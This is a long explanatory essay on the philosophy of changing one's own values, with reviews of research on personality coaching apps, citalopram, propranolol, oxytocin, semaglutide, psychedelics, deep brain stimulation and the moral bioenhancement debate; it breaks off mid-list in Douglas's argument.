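# Helping a Person Change Their Own Values

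## What a person asks for when they ask to value different things

People sometimes want help changing what they care about, rather than help getting it. They may ask a friend, therapist, member of the clergy or doctor to help them become more generous, stop feeling jealous, lose a prejudice or fall out of love. Philosophers have tried to work out what it would take to answer such requests well. This is difficult because people normally judge help by their values, meaning what they care about and would defend on reflection, and here the help changes those values.

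In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes a man called Giang who wants a small change in his values. Giang prizes seriousness in his books, films, work and conversation. He places no value on frivolity and cannot understand why anyone does. When his friends joke together, he knows he could join in and even enjoy it, since he has a dry wit, but he thinks it would waste time. Yet he would like his preference for seriousness to be slightly weaker, though not gone, with a little more room for frivolity. His friend Gail strikes the balance he admires, and he feels sure that if he spends more time with her, his preferences will gradually move towards hers. Should he spend more time with her for that reason?

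It is hard to say what would show that Gail's company had done Giang good, because by his current values an evening of banter is a waste of time. This is so even though he is not ill, nobody is deceiving him, and the outcome has little moral importance.

### Wanting to want

The usual vocabulary for Giang's wish comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have or not have a certain desire. Frankfurt thought that many animals have first-order desires but that only humans appear to have second-order ones.

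One of Harry Frankfurt's examples shows that a person can want to desire something without actually desiring it. A physician who treats drug addicts believes he would help them better if he knew what their craving is like, so he wants to feel some inclination to take the drug. But he may have no desire to take it, and he may take precautions so that he can't.

More often a person wants to act on one particular desire rather than another. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, but he wants the desire to refrain to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt calls this kind of wish a second-order volition. He contrasts the unwilling addict with a "wanton", who may have the same two conflicting desires but does not care which one he acts on.

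Giang only partly resembles the physician and the addict. He has little or no desire to be frivolous. He wants to acquire that desire and, unlike the physician, to act on it once he has it. The addict needs help with a conflict he already has, and Frankfurt holds that anyone who wants a desire to govern their conduct must already have that desire to some degree. Removing an obstacle might be enough for the addict, but it would not be enough for Giang.

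According to Frankfurt, a person may form a second-order desire capriciously or for reasons that have nothing to do with morality. He observed that some people intend to be nasty but find themselves moved by kindness. A helper therefore cannot assume that a change would be an improvement just because the person wants it.

### A craving, an emotion, a trait, a commitment

People use the same words ("I wish I weren't like this") to ask for quite different changes. Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) helps to separate them by distinguishing between wanting a thing and valuing it. A squash player who is losing humiliatingly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without placing any value at all on the injury.

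A craving is the clearest case of wanting something without valuing it. On Watson's account, appetites arise and persist independently of what a person judges to be good, so a smoker who asks to lose the craving for tobacco may keep every value they had before. But losing an appetite can also mean losing something worthwhile. Watson points out that people value some activities only because they have the appetite for them, and he thinks this explains why many feel uneasy at the idea of living without hunger, fed by tasteless capsules.

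Emotions are closer to a person's values. Anger and fear are partly impulses to attack or flee, but Watson adds that most emotions also involve beliefs and some sort of valuation. Resenting a colleague partly means thinking they behaved badly. Someone who asks to stop resenting them is asking to mind the act less, or to see it differently.

A character trait is a lasting tendency to be motivated in the same way across many situations. Changing a trait means changing a person's motives, the psychological states that lead them to act unless another motive opposes them. An impatient father who already values patience wants motives that fit his values.

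When a person asks for a new moral commitment, there is no existing commitment for the change to serve. Suppose a woman believes that she owes nothing to strangers, admires people who believe otherwise, and asks to become one of them. Changing her view would not help her live up to her commitments, because she has none to strangers. Giang's case falls between hers and the father's. He wants to be lighter company, which is partly a matter of motive, but he also thinks frivolity is a waste of time, and that judgement would have to soften.

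### Treatment and enhancement

The purpose of a change in medicine is health. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015), writers on the subject standardly use "enhancement" for biomedical interventions that improve human form or functioning beyond what is necessary to restore or sustain health. Treatment stays within that limit. The same technique can be either, depending on its use. For example, surgery that strengthens an ankle treats an injured cyclist but enhances a healthy one who wants to win races. Evenings with Gail do not count as enhancement on this definition because they aren't biomedical, but a drug with the same effect on Giang would.

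The line is harder to maintain when the change is in someone's mind. In *Listening to Prozac*, the psychiatrist Peter Kramer described a young woman he treated for depression. An older antidepressant, Tofranil, relieved most of her symptoms, but one or two remained. Kramer prescribed Prozac after American regulators approved it. Within weeks, according to a review of the book in The New York Review of Books, her depression had lifted completely and her entire personality had changed. She had suffered from low self-esteem, lack of energy and hopelessness since before anyone could have diagnosed her.

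Kramer may have only treated an illness, or he may have treated it and then remade a healthy woman. Her lifelong gloom could be counted as part of the disease, but a doctor could then say the same of many traits that patients dislike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is not hard to coin new maladies to justify an enhancement. Looking back on the book, Kramer (2009) described the possibility that had interested him, a substance that moves someone from a normal but socially disadvantaged state to another normal state that people consider more desirable. He called this "cosmetic psychopharmacology". When a doctor is treating an illness, the goal of health makes it less pressing to ask who considers the new state more desirable.

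### Means, ends and the measure of success

Many changes of taste don't change what a person ultimately wants. Pettigrew tells of his brother, who refused to learn to like broccoli because he would then end up eating it, and he hated it. The joke works because his brother wanted to enjoy his food all along, and learning to like broccoli would have given him one more way to do that.

In Pettigrew's example, Giang wants to value frivolity more for its own sake, which would change one of his ends. If he instead wanted to learn to joke so that people would listen to his serious opinions, Gail would be teaching him a technique, and he could judge the lessons by the values he already has.

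Pettigrew considers the view that a deeper end stays constant even here, because Giang always wants to get whatever he prefers at the time, but finds it too permissive. It would commit people to accepting any change of values, however drastic, that left them better satisfied afterwards. He doubts that someone so ready to give up their values could be said to hold them.

When a person's ends stay fixed, help can be judged by a fixed standard, which is whether the person gets more of what they want. Decision theorists make this exact using utility, a number for how much a person values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. On the orthodox theory, a rational person picks an option with the highest expected utility. In Pettigrew's example, a learner driver must decide whether to practise for a test four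 weeks away. The numbers below are invented. Practising lowers the utility of every outcome by 2 because the learner finds it tedious.

| Option | Passes | Fails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practises | utility 8, probability 0.9 | utility 0, probability 0.1 | (0.9 × 8) + (0.1 × 0) = 7.2 |
| Does not practise | utility 10, probability 0.4 | utility 2, probability 0.6 | (0.4 × 10) + (0.6 × 2) = 5.2 |

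The learner should practise. A good instructor could raise the 0.9 chance of passing with practice, and a frank friend could correct the learner's belief that the chance without practice is above 0.4. Neither changes the utilities, so everyone involved can agree afterwards on whether the help was good.

Doubling every utility and adding 1 is like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and it doesn't change the learner's choice. Only the order of the outcomes and the relative sizes of the gaps between them are meaningful.

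Giang has two sets of utilities to choose from. Suppose his present self assigns 3 to a year of evenings with Gail and 6 to a year of serious reading. His later self, after the year with Gail, assigns 7 to the evenings and 5 to the reading. Each set describes him accurately at the time he holds it, and the formula works equally well with either. He can't settle the matter by noting that 7 is more than 6, because nothing yet guarantees that the two selves use the same scale.

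In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard argues that it can be rational to aspire to new values even though doing so is not the best way to satisfy one's current preferences. She holds that a decision theory confined to a single moment cannot explain how this is rational.

### Whether the wish supplies its own measure

Giang wants to value frivolity more, and Pettigrew accepts that Gail's company succeeds in his case if he comes to do so. But Pettigrew does not think that a person's wish to change their values can supply the missing standard in general, for two reasons.

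Second-order desires can change along with first-order ones. After a year with Gail, Giang might find his old wish for balance timid and want to be sillier still, and it is unclear which of the two wishes should be the test. Also, when people's desires clash with the desires they would like to have, they can resolve the clash by changing either one. Someone who enjoys reality television but wishes they preferred Handel can cultivate a taste for Handel or drop the snobbery. Pettigrew finds no principled reason why the higher desire should win. He grants that reflection may expose a muddle in a person's values, but if the values were already in order, he asks how anyone would judge that reflection had improved them: "by the lights of the old values or the new ones?"

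Frankfurt thought that a person can stop the regress of desires about desires by committing decisively to one of them, after which no further question arises. That may well settle the matter at the time, but it helps less if the person later commits just as decisively to something else.

The experimental philosopher Joshua Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, raises a different doubt, about whether second-order desires (desires about one's own desires) mark out the true self. Many people think that a heroin addict who hates her craving is truly herself when she resists it. Knobe reverses the case with Sandra, who feels a visceral aversion to heroin but wishes she could lose it and fit in with her friends, who all use the drug. If second-order desires marked out the true self, the true Sandra would be the one who wants to want heroin, but people tend not to see her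 that way. Knobe reads the experimental research as showing that people identify the true self with whatever draws a person towards what is good. Where neither option is better, as with a student torn between two university subjects, he reports that most people identify the true self with the unreflective urge rather than the considered plan.

These findings are about how observers judge, and observers may judge badly. But the findings are awkward for a helper who claims to be on the side of the real Giang, because the helper may simply prefer jokes.

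### Three questions for a helper

Anyone who receives a request like Giang's, or a more serious one, has to ask first whether the person can foresee the change. Giang can do this better than most, since he can watch Gail and see roughly what he would become, but he has not felt what it is like to care about frivolity. Philosophers use the term "transformative experiences" for changes that both teach a person something they could not have learned beforehand and alter their core preferences.

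A person who asks to change their values also raises the question of whose values should be used to judge the result. The obvious candidates are the person's own values before and after the change, and philosophers have proposed rules for weighing the two. The helper's values may also influence the judgment, as may those of the people who have to live with the changed person.

The last question is whether it matters how the change came about. Gail's influence is slow, and Giang could stop seeing her. A pill might produce the same preferences overnight, and a flatterer might produce them without his noticing. Frankfurt imagined a man whom someone else had deliberately turned into an addict and who was delighted to be one. In Frankfurt's view, this man may still take the drug of his own free will, and he and the person who addicted him may both be fully responsible for his taking it. A critic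 could answer that the man's delight is a product of what was done to him, so it cannot show that addicting him was all right.

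## What coaching, drugs and brain stimulation can change

Existing methods act on things close to values, such as traits, moods, cravings and choices in laboratory games. No drug on the market would give Giang a taste for frivolity overnight. The experiment closest to Giang's request used a phone app, and its participants chose how they wanted to change.

### Three months with a chatbot coach

Psychologists usually describe personality by five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience, and negative emotionality (often called neuroticism), which is a tendency towards anxiety, anger and low mood. Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention*, tested an app called PEACH, short for "personality coach", on 1,523 adults. Each person chose one trait to increase or decrease,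 from nine options that excluded increasing negative emotionality.

The participants were German-speaking adults in Switzerland who had answered university mailings, flyers and social media ads. They could join only if they wanted to change a trait, were not in psychotherapy or psychiatric treatment, and passed an online mental health check. Allemand, Olaru and colleagues (2024) report in *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?* that 26.7% wanted less negative emotionality, 26.1% more conscientiousness and 24.6% more extraversion. Of the 874 people who filled in at least one weekly questionnaire, 57 had chosen to become less agreeable.

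The participants exchanged messages with a chatbot twice a day for three months. It taught them about the trait, set small tasks, and gave feedback and encouragement. Its designers wanted people to notice the gap between how they were and how they wished to be, draw on their existing strengths, understand their own assumptions better, and practise new behaviour. *Intervention-related correlated change between personality traits and self-esteem* (Allemand, Olaru and colleagues, 2024), another analysis of the same trial, describes how practice might alter a trait. Someone who wants to be more conscientious makes an if-then plan to clear their desk and follows it until clearing the desk is a habit. They start to react differently to tidy surroundings, and eventually they tidy the rest of the house.

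Stieger and colleagues randomly assigned some people to wait a month before starting the coaching, and those who got it reported greater change than those who were waiting. Researchers measure such changes with *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, or how widely scores are spread. People who wanted more of a trait rated themselves higher by a *d* of 0.52, and people who wanted less rated themselves lower by 0.58. A shift of 0.52 would move an average member of a group to about the 70th percentile of the group's original scores.

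Friends, relatives and partners also rated the participants. They noticed a smaller increase (*d* = 0.35) in people who wanted more of a trait. Their ratings of people who wanted less of a trait fell by 0.22, which was not statistically significant. The changes were still present three months after the coaching ended.

The randomised comparison covers only the first month, because the waiting group then began coaching too. Later changes could reflect regression to the mean, because people who sign up at an unusually anxious time tend to be calmer later, whatever they do. But Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2022), in *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, found that people in the waiting group did not move towards their goals during that month, which makes this explanation less likely.

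Dropout is a bigger problem. Only 36% of those who filled in the first questionnaire filled in the last one, and they were somewhat more conscientious from the start. A year after the coaching, 157 people still answered. Their changes had lasted, and those who wanted less negative emotionality had moved further in that direction. But these 157 were more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic than the people who had stopped answering. The results therefore describe people who persisted with the app, who may be the ones who change most easily.

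### Which parts of a trait moved

Each broad trait covers several narrower ones, called facets. Olaru and colleagues examined which facets had changed in the three largest groups, using data from the 552 people who completed the questionnaire at the end of the coaching. The figures below are changes in self-ratings since the start, in standard deviations.

| Goal | Facet | End of coaching | Three months later |
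|---|---|---|---|
| Less negative emotionality | Anxiety | −0.57 | −0.89 |
| | Depression | −0.22 | −0.36 |
| | Emotional volatility | −0.36 | −0.39 |
| More conscientiousness | Productiveness | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| | Organisation | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| | Responsibility | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.19 (not significant) |
| More extraversion | Sociability | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| | Assertiveness | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.15 (not significant) |
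| | Energy | 0.20 (not significant) | 0.17 (not significant) |

People who wanted to be more conscientious came to see themselves as more productive and better organised, but on most questions about responsibility they did not rate themselves higher. They rated themselves as steadier and more dependable, but no less careless. Those who wanted less negative emotionality became more optimistic after setbacks and more comfortable with themselves, but did not report feeling sad less often. Olaru and colleagues interpret this as better coping and self-acceptance.

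The people who wanted more extraversion were mostly single and mostly men, and Olaru and colleagues suggest that many of them may have wanted to improve their chances of finding a partner, which may explain the very large rise in sociability. If so, they were acquiring a means to an end they already had, as Pettigrew's brother would have done by learning to like broccoli, and need not have come to value company for its own sake.

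### Changed people or changed self-descriptions

Someone who scores higher on sociability after three months of coaching may be going to more parties. They may also have spent those months thinking of themselves as becoming more sociable, and answered accordingly. They chose the goal, knew what the coaching was for, and no doubt hoped it had worked.

Observer ratings are a partial check on self-reports, and they give limited support. In the facet analysis, observers saw no significant change in any part of negative emotionality or conscientiousness. By the follow-up they saw the extraversion group as more assertive (*d* = 0.40), which is odd, because the participants' own ratings of assertiveness had barely moved. Olaru and colleagues suggest why observers might miss a real change. Most had known the participant well, perhaps for years, and may have dismissed new behaviour as a passing phase.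 A friend may never see how organised someone is at work, and someone who has learned to talk to strangers may act no differently with their mother. The observer samples were also small. These explanations are reasonable, but similar ones could be given for almost any failure to confirm a self-report.

The mismatch also appears in studies that didn't use the app. *Four types of change and self-other agreement on change in personality traits* followed students through college and found that their own reports of how they had changed did not correlate significantly with other people's on any of 17 measures, although the two had agreed well about what the students were like at the start. People seem to agree much more on what someone is like than on how that person is changing. *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change* examined divorce, illness and other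 upheavals, and nearly all the effects appeared either in people's own ratings or in those of others, but not in both.

Researchers can also look beyond questionnaire answers by measuring automatic associations. In *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly in older and younger adults*, Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025) gave 165 people aged 19 to 78 eight weekly two-hour group sessions on handling emotions and then on social skills. Participants' ratings of their own emotional stability rose by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale in each half of the course. They also took an implicit association test, which times how quickly people pair words about themselves with words such as "calm", on the assumption that they are faster when the pairing fits how they automatically see themselves.

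On this implicit test, extraversion rose but emotional stability did not. A year later the participants still rated themselves as emotionally stable, while their self-rated extraversion had slipped slightly. This analysis did not compare the trained group with an untrained one, so it cannot show how much of the change the course caused. The implicit test does not settle what people are really like either, since it measures associations and not conduct. But if the training had changed participants' emotional stability and not only how they rated it, one would expect a rise on both measures.

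Self-esteem may explain part of the pattern. In the PEACH data, Allemand and colleagues found that people whose traits changed most in the desired direction also tended to gain most in self-esteem. The link was strongest for negative emotionality and was similar in all three groups. Perhaps the coaching made people think better of themselves, and this affected all their answers. Even people who were working on other traits came to feel more comfortable with themselves. But thinking better of oneself is a real change, and for someone who asked to worry less, it might be a large part of what they wanted.

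The supplement to *A Systematic Review of Volitional Personality Change Research* (2024) pools seven intervention studies, including PEACH, and estimates an average effect of 0.22 standard deviations. The confidence interval runs from 0.005 to 0.433, so the true average could be close to zero. The estimates for conscientiousness (0.31) and extraversion (0.38) were statistically significant, but those for agreeableness, neuroticism and openness were not. The supplement also estimates that people who strongly want to change shift by about 0.14 in three months without any programme, compared with 0.04 for people in general. These figures come from different samples and designs, so subtracting one from another could mislead, but much of a programme's apparent effect may be change that participants would have made without it.

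Therapy for mental illness has a longer record. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (2017) pooled 207 studies, most of them clinical, and found an average change of 0.37 standard deviations over about 24 weeks, which lasted after treatment. The largest change was a drop in neuroticism. Patients had usually sought relief from depression or anxiety, and their personalities changed as a by-product.

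Researchers in the field know about these weaknesses. Asselmann, Allemand and colleagues (2026), in *Volitional Personality Development*, call for trials that compare active programmes, measure behaviour as well as self-ratings and ratings by others, and follow participants for a long time. Comparing active programmes matters most for the question of self-description, because both groups would expect to improve.

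### Citalopram and the price of pain

A drug can alter a motive without the practice that coaching requires, and without the person having asked for the change. The most detailed evidence concerns citalopram, an antidepressant in the same family as Prozac, which Kramer prescribed. Citalopram prolongs the effect of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, by slowing its removal.

*How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) describes an experiment that Molly Crockett and colleagues published in 2010. Volunteers took citalopram, a drug that increases serotonin activity, and a placebo on separate occasions, and neither they nor the researchers knew which was which. Each time, they judged moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to push a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five workers. On citalopram they were less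 willing to approve of harming one person to save many. The effect appeared only in vivid, personal cases like the footbridge, and almost entirely among people who scored high on an empathy questionnaire.

These judgements were about imaginary cases. *Normal Human Variation*, a paper on the ethics of enhancement, points out that they also concerned harm to an innocent person, often in situations with no agreed right answer. So it would be rash to infer that citalopram would make someone hesitate to tackle a hijacker.

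Citalopram might also have made people more inclined to hold back in general, without changing their concern for the victim. Siegel and Crockett discuss evidence that people in an unpleasant emotional state tend to answer "no, that is not permissible" whether the question asks about harming or about failing to harm. Serotonin also helps people hold back from acting when they expect something bad to happen.

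*Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment that could separate these possibilities. Eighty-nine healthy volunteers took either a single 30 mg dose of citalopram or a placebo. The experimenters adjusted an electric shock to the wrist until each volunteer found it mildly painful. The volunteer then made 172 choices between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The money always went to the volunteer, but the shocks went sometimes to the volunteer and sometimes to an anonymous stranger. At the end a computer carried out one of the choices, so any decision might have real consequences. In some trials the volunteer had to act to increase the pain, and in others to reduce it, so a drug that merely discouraged action would have affected the two kinds of trial differently.

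The researchers fitted a simple model to the choices. Leaving out an adjustment for people's greater sensitivity to losses than to gains, the value to the volunteer of an option with *m* more money and *s* more shocks is

(1 − κ) × *m* − κ × *s*

where κ (kappa) measures how much the volunteer minds the shocks. When κ is 0, the volunteer will accept any number of shocks for more money. As κ approaches 1, they will pay more and more to prevent a single shock. The volunteer is indifferent when the two terms are equal, which happens when each shock earns κ/(1 − κ) in money. To take invented figures in pounds, a κ of 0.25 puts the price of a shock at about 33p, and a κ of 0.4 puts it at about 67p.

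Each person had one κ for their own pain and another for the stranger's. On the placebo, most people wanted more money to shock the stranger than to shock themselves, with averages of 44p and 35p per shock. On citalopram, the averages rose to 73p for the stranger and 60p for themselves, and over the whole task people chose 35 fewer shocks for others and 30 fewer for themselves. The drug did not change their pain thresholds, and its effect did not come from a reluctance to act. The effect was larger in people who received a higher dose for their body weight.

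Citalopram comes closer than anything in the coaching studies to changing how much something matters to a person. It changed the volunteers' utilities but not their probabilities. However, it raised the amount of money they would give up to avoid their own pain about as much as the amount they would give up to spare a stranger, so it did not specifically make them more altruistic. The volunteers had not asked to become gentler. The researchers timed the task for when the drug was at its peak, so the experiment cannot show whether one dose still has any effect the following week.

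Crockett and colleagues also gave 86 other volunteers either a placebo or levodopa, which raises levels of dopamine, another chemical messenger. People on levodopa no longer put a clearly higher price on the stranger's pain than on their own, and on average they gave the stranger ten more shocks than people on placebo did. This effect was weaker, and the test of whether the two drugs differed in this respect was inconclusive.

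Other experiments with serotonin had mixed moral effects. Siegel and Crockett report that two weeks of citalopram made people less self-interested in a game in which they could cooperate, take advantage of a partner or be charitable. In another game, one player proposes how to split some money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. People on citalopram refused unfair offers less often, which may suit someone who wants to be kinder but not someone who wants to stand up for themselves. Schleim (2022) observes in *Grounded in Biology* that drug experiments had used dilemmas and games of this sort without trying to improve anyone's moral competence, and that philosophers do not agree on what a good moral decision is.

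### Prejudice and trust

The drug experiment most relevant to someone who wants to lose a prejudice used propranolol, a heart medicine that blocks some effects of adrenaline and related messengers. In 2012 Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues gave 36 white volunteers either one 40 mg dose or a placebo. An hour or two later they took an implicit association test, which measured how readily they linked black and white faces with good and bad words. The placebo group showed the usual bias in favour of white faces, and the propranolol group showed none. The two groups did not differ in their answers to direct questions about their racial attitudes.

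This small study has drawn a lot of attention, and its results are easy to overinterpret. The drug may have dampened a quick emotional reaction that slows people's responses on the test. The researchers did not measure whether the volunteers treated anyone differently, or whether the effect outlasted the drug. Someone ashamed of flinching at strangers might welcome a weaker reaction, but the drug would presumably not change a person's belief that other races are inferior.

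Research on oxytocin shows the risk of relying on small studies. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues had men play a game in which an investor could send money to a stranger. The experimenters tripled the money, and the stranger could return some of it or none. Of the 29 investors who had inhaled oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, 13 sent everything they could, compared with 6 of the 29 who had inhaled a placebo. The result helped give oxytocin its reputation as a drug that makes people trust each other.

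Later attempts to repeat the finding gave mixed results, but they had left out a brief moment of social contact between the players that the original study had allowed. In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues, including one of the original researchers, published a replication with 677 participants whose methods they had registered in advance. The version of the experiment that included the contact had a better than 95% chance of detecting an effect of the size first reported, and it found none. An unplanned analysis hinted that oxytocin might help people with little trust to begin with, in the version without contact. The registered result is much stronger evidence than that hint, so the research does not justify offering oxytocin to a suspicious person as a tested way to become trusting.

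### Drugs that quiet a craving

Drugs have a better record with appetites. Semaglutide, a treatment for diabetes and obesity, imitates GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces hunger. Patients taking it for their weight often said they had also lost interest in alcohol, and in 2025 Christian Hendershot and colleagues published a trial testing this effect. They gave weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks to 48 adults who had alcohol use disorder but were not seeking treatment.

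In a small, short trial of low-dose semaglutide, people taking the drug drank roughly half a standard deviation less alcohol in a laboratory session where it was freely available. In their ordinary lives, they reported weaker craving and had fewer drinks on the days they drank, but they did not drink on fewer days.

Like the smoker who asks to lose a craving for tobacco, a drinker who already wants to drink less can judge the injections by their existing values. But these volunteers had not sought help for their drinking, and some may have been content with it.

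An appetite that a drug suppresses can also return. In an extension of a large obesity trial, people who stopped semaglutide regained about two-thirds of their lost weight within a year. A nine-week trial cannot show whether craving for alcohol comes back in the same way.

### Psychedelics and the trouble with expectation

Psychedelics such as psilocybin, the active substance in magic mushrooms, alter perception and emotion for hours, and many people say afterwards that the experience changed what they care about. In 2011 Katherine MacLean and colleagues reported on about fifty healthy volunteers who had taken a high dose of psilocybin in supervised sessions. Openness to experience rose in those who had a full mystical experience, and more than a year later was still above its original level. Openness includes an interest in art, ideas and unfamiliar values, so Giang might have wanted this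 change.

The volunteers had, however, sought out a psychedelic experience, and most people can tell whether they have taken a psychedelic or a placebo, so it is hard to separate the drug's effects from those of people's hopes. Schleim argues that the two can't be sharply separated anyway, because every drug acts on a person with particular beliefs in a particular setting. He cites a classic experiment in which people received adrenaline but believed it was a vitamin. Those who had not been warned about a racing heart became more euphoric in cheerful company than those who had been warned, and something similar happened with anger. He also notes a study in the United States in which people with less education and lower incomes described transcendent experiences in religious terms, while richer and better educated people described theirs in aesthetic terms. On this view, what a psychedelic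 changes in someone depends a good deal on their company and expectations.

Psilocybin's effects on personality look less special when compared with those of an ordinary antidepressant. In 2023 Brandon Weiss and colleagues analysed a trial in which 59 people with depression received either psilocybin with psychological support or six weeks of escitalopram, a close relative of citalopram. Neuroticism fell and openness rose in both groups, and neuroticism was still lower six months later. The researchers found no significant differences between the treatments on any personality measure. Some of the change in both groups probably came from recovering from depression.

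A few studies have looked at beliefs and values directly. Taylor Lyons and Robin Carhart-Harris reported in 2018 that seven patients with depression felt closer to nature and held less authoritarian political views after psilocybin. The comparison group was seven people who had not taken the drug, and the patients were not randomly chosen, so the result does little more than justify a proper study. Christopher Timmermann and colleagues surveyed people before and after psychedelic ceremonies and reported in 2021 that they had moved away from the belief that the world is purely physical, a change that lasted up to six months. Sandeep Nayak and colleagues later surveyed people before and after a psychedelic experience and found no change in whether they counted themselves as atheists or believers, only a somewhat greater readiness to attribute minds to other things.

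People who expect a psychedelic to improve them can report that it has, even when they took a placebo. Balázs Szigeti and colleagues had 191 people who took very small doses of psychedelics disguise their own capsules, so that they did not know whether a given week's supply was real. After four weeks, the drug and placebo groups had improved by similar amounts on several psychological measures. Doses that small produce no hallucinations, so the result does not show that a full psychedelic session works by expectation.

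### Electrodes and personality

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that deliver a continuous current to a small region of the brain. Doctors use it mainly for Parkinson's disease, where it can greatly reduce tremor and stiffness. Some patients and their families have also reported changes in character, such as impulsiveness, euphoria or apathy. In 2006 Michael Schüpbach and colleagues described 29 patients who had done well by medical standards. Many still felt strange to themselves, and some had trouble in their marriages or at work.

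Researchers disagree about how often brain stimulation changes personality and identity. In 2018 Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues searched more than 1,500 articles and found that ethicists had written a great deal about such changes, but few studies had examined patients directly, and much of the discussion relied on a handful of single cases. They called this literature a bubble that might need deflating. Jonathan Pugh and colleagues replied that it should be deflated but not burst, because a shortage of good studies is not evidence that the effects are rare.

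Even when a patient clearly changes, it is hard to tell whether the stimulation is the cause. Parkinson's disease itself affects mood and motivation, and doctors usually cut the dose of dopamine drugs after surgery, which can bring on apathy. A patient who can suddenly move again may also quarrel with a spouse who has spent years as a carer, even if the stimulation hasn't affected the patient's personality.

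### Precision, durability and reversibility

The methods differ in how precisely they can be targeted, how long their effects last, and whether the person can reverse them. The table omits oxytocin because the effect that made it interesting did not replicate.

| Method | Precision | Longest follow-up | Going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching | Person picks the trait, but only some facets move and self-esteem rises too | One year, among the few who still answered | Unstudied |
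| Citalopram, one dose | Raises the price of one's own pain and a stranger's alike | Hours | Probably wears off |
| Propranolol, one dose | Affects a test of automatic bias and leaves stated attitudes alone | One to two hours | Probably wears off |
| Semaglutide | Weakens craving for alcohol, and hunger as well | Nine weeks, during treatment | Appetite for food returns after stopping |
| Psychedelics | Poor, since effects vary with setting and expectation | More than a year in some volunteers | No way to undo an experience |
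| Deep brain stimulation | Surgeons choose the site, but effects on character are side effects | Years, while the current is on | Doctors can adjust or stop the current |

A change can be reversible in more than one sense. Doctors can switch off a brain stimulator in seconds, and in one Dutch case this left a patient to choose between two very different states. A person who regrets becoming more sociable could presumably stop going out, but by then they may no longer want to. Drugs that wear off within a day are the safest to try, but for the same reason they are poorly suited to someone who wants lasting change.

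None of these studies shows a person choosing a value, undergoing an intervention, and coming to hold that value for its own sake. Participants in the PEACH trial chose the direction of their change, but the questionnaires measured how they usually felt and behaved. A person can become more organised without caring more about order. Citalopram changed how much people would give up to prevent pain, but they had not chosen this change, and they took only one pill. Some people who took psychedelics reported new beliefs and attachments, but they had not chosen these in advance, and the studies could not rule out expectation as the cause.

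## The case for and against moral bioenhancement

Moral bioenhancement is the use of drugs or other biomedical means to give a person morally better motives. Philosophers have debated its ethics since 2008, and many of them write as if a drug that reliably did this already existed. The idea is older than the debate. In 1971 the psychologist Kenneth Clark, whose research had contributed to the court ruling against segregated American schools, told the American Psychological Association that a world with nuclear weapons needed biochemical means of controlling human cruelty. People remembered the speech as a call for "peace pills", and it damaged his reputation.

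The debate matters to anyone who receives a request like Giang's because it offers a way to judge a change in values by whether it makes the person morally better. This test doesn't depend on the person's old values or their new ones.

### Better motives and a biased judge

Many opponents of enhancement argue that it helps the user at other people's expense. Someone who takes a drug to become cleverer may beat others to a job. In *Moral Enhancement* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Douglas looked for a kind of enhancement that would avoid this objection. On his definition, a person morally enhances herself if she changes herself in a way that can reasonably be expected to make her future motives, taken together, morally better than they would otherwise have been.

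Thomas Douglas defines moral enhancement as a change that can reasonably be expected to give a person better future motives, taken together, than they would otherwise have had. A drug that calms a violent man could therefore count even if it made him a little slower to defend a stranger. Douglas relies on reasonable expectation because otherwise it would be hard to tell in advance whether a pill was an enhancement. He allows any means, so evenings with a kind friend could also qualify. He does not claim that the person will have a better character or always act better.

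People disagree about which motives are good. Some philosophers think the best motive is a belief reached by correct reasoning, and others put more weight on emotions such as sympathy. The answer may also depend on the person, since extra sympathy might improve someone who feels little of it but not someone already overwhelmed by it. Douglas tries to avoid the dispute by focusing on weakening bad motives instead of adding good ones. He calls an emotion "counter-moral" if it interferes with every plausible kind of good motive, or if everyone would consider it a bad motive. One of his examples is a strong aversion to certain racial groups, which can bias a person who is trying to reason fairly and can also limit their sympathy, so both groups of philosophers have reason to want less of it. Another is the impulse to violent aggression, though he notes that a situation sometimes requires this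 impulse, as when one person attacks another in the street.

Douglas (2011), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, describes a judge, James, who grew up in a racist environment and knows that emotional reactions from his childhood still bias him. When a defendant is African-American, James is more inclined to advise jurors in a way that suggests guilt, or to recommend a harsher sentence. A drug is available that would reduce the bias.

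If the drug works, James will weigh the evidence with less interference, and we can reasonably expect his motives to be better overall. He already believes that he should treat defendants equally, so he does not need a new value. Propranolol is the nearest real drug to the one he needs. It removed the usual bias on an implicit association test in one small study, but nobody has shown that it makes a judge's sentences fairer.

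### Why Smith may take the pill

To argue that taking such a drug is permissible, Douglas imagines a man called Smith and makes five assumptions about him:

1. Smith can take a pill, or undergo some other biomedical intervention, after which he can reasonably expect to have better motives than he would otherwise have had.
2. Without it, he can expect to have some motives that are actually bad, and not just less good than they might be.
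3. The pill works by weakening one or more of his emotions.
4. It has no effects except the psychological changes needed to improve his motives, and whatever follows from those changes.
5. He is free to take it or not, and if he takes it he does so for the best possible reasons.

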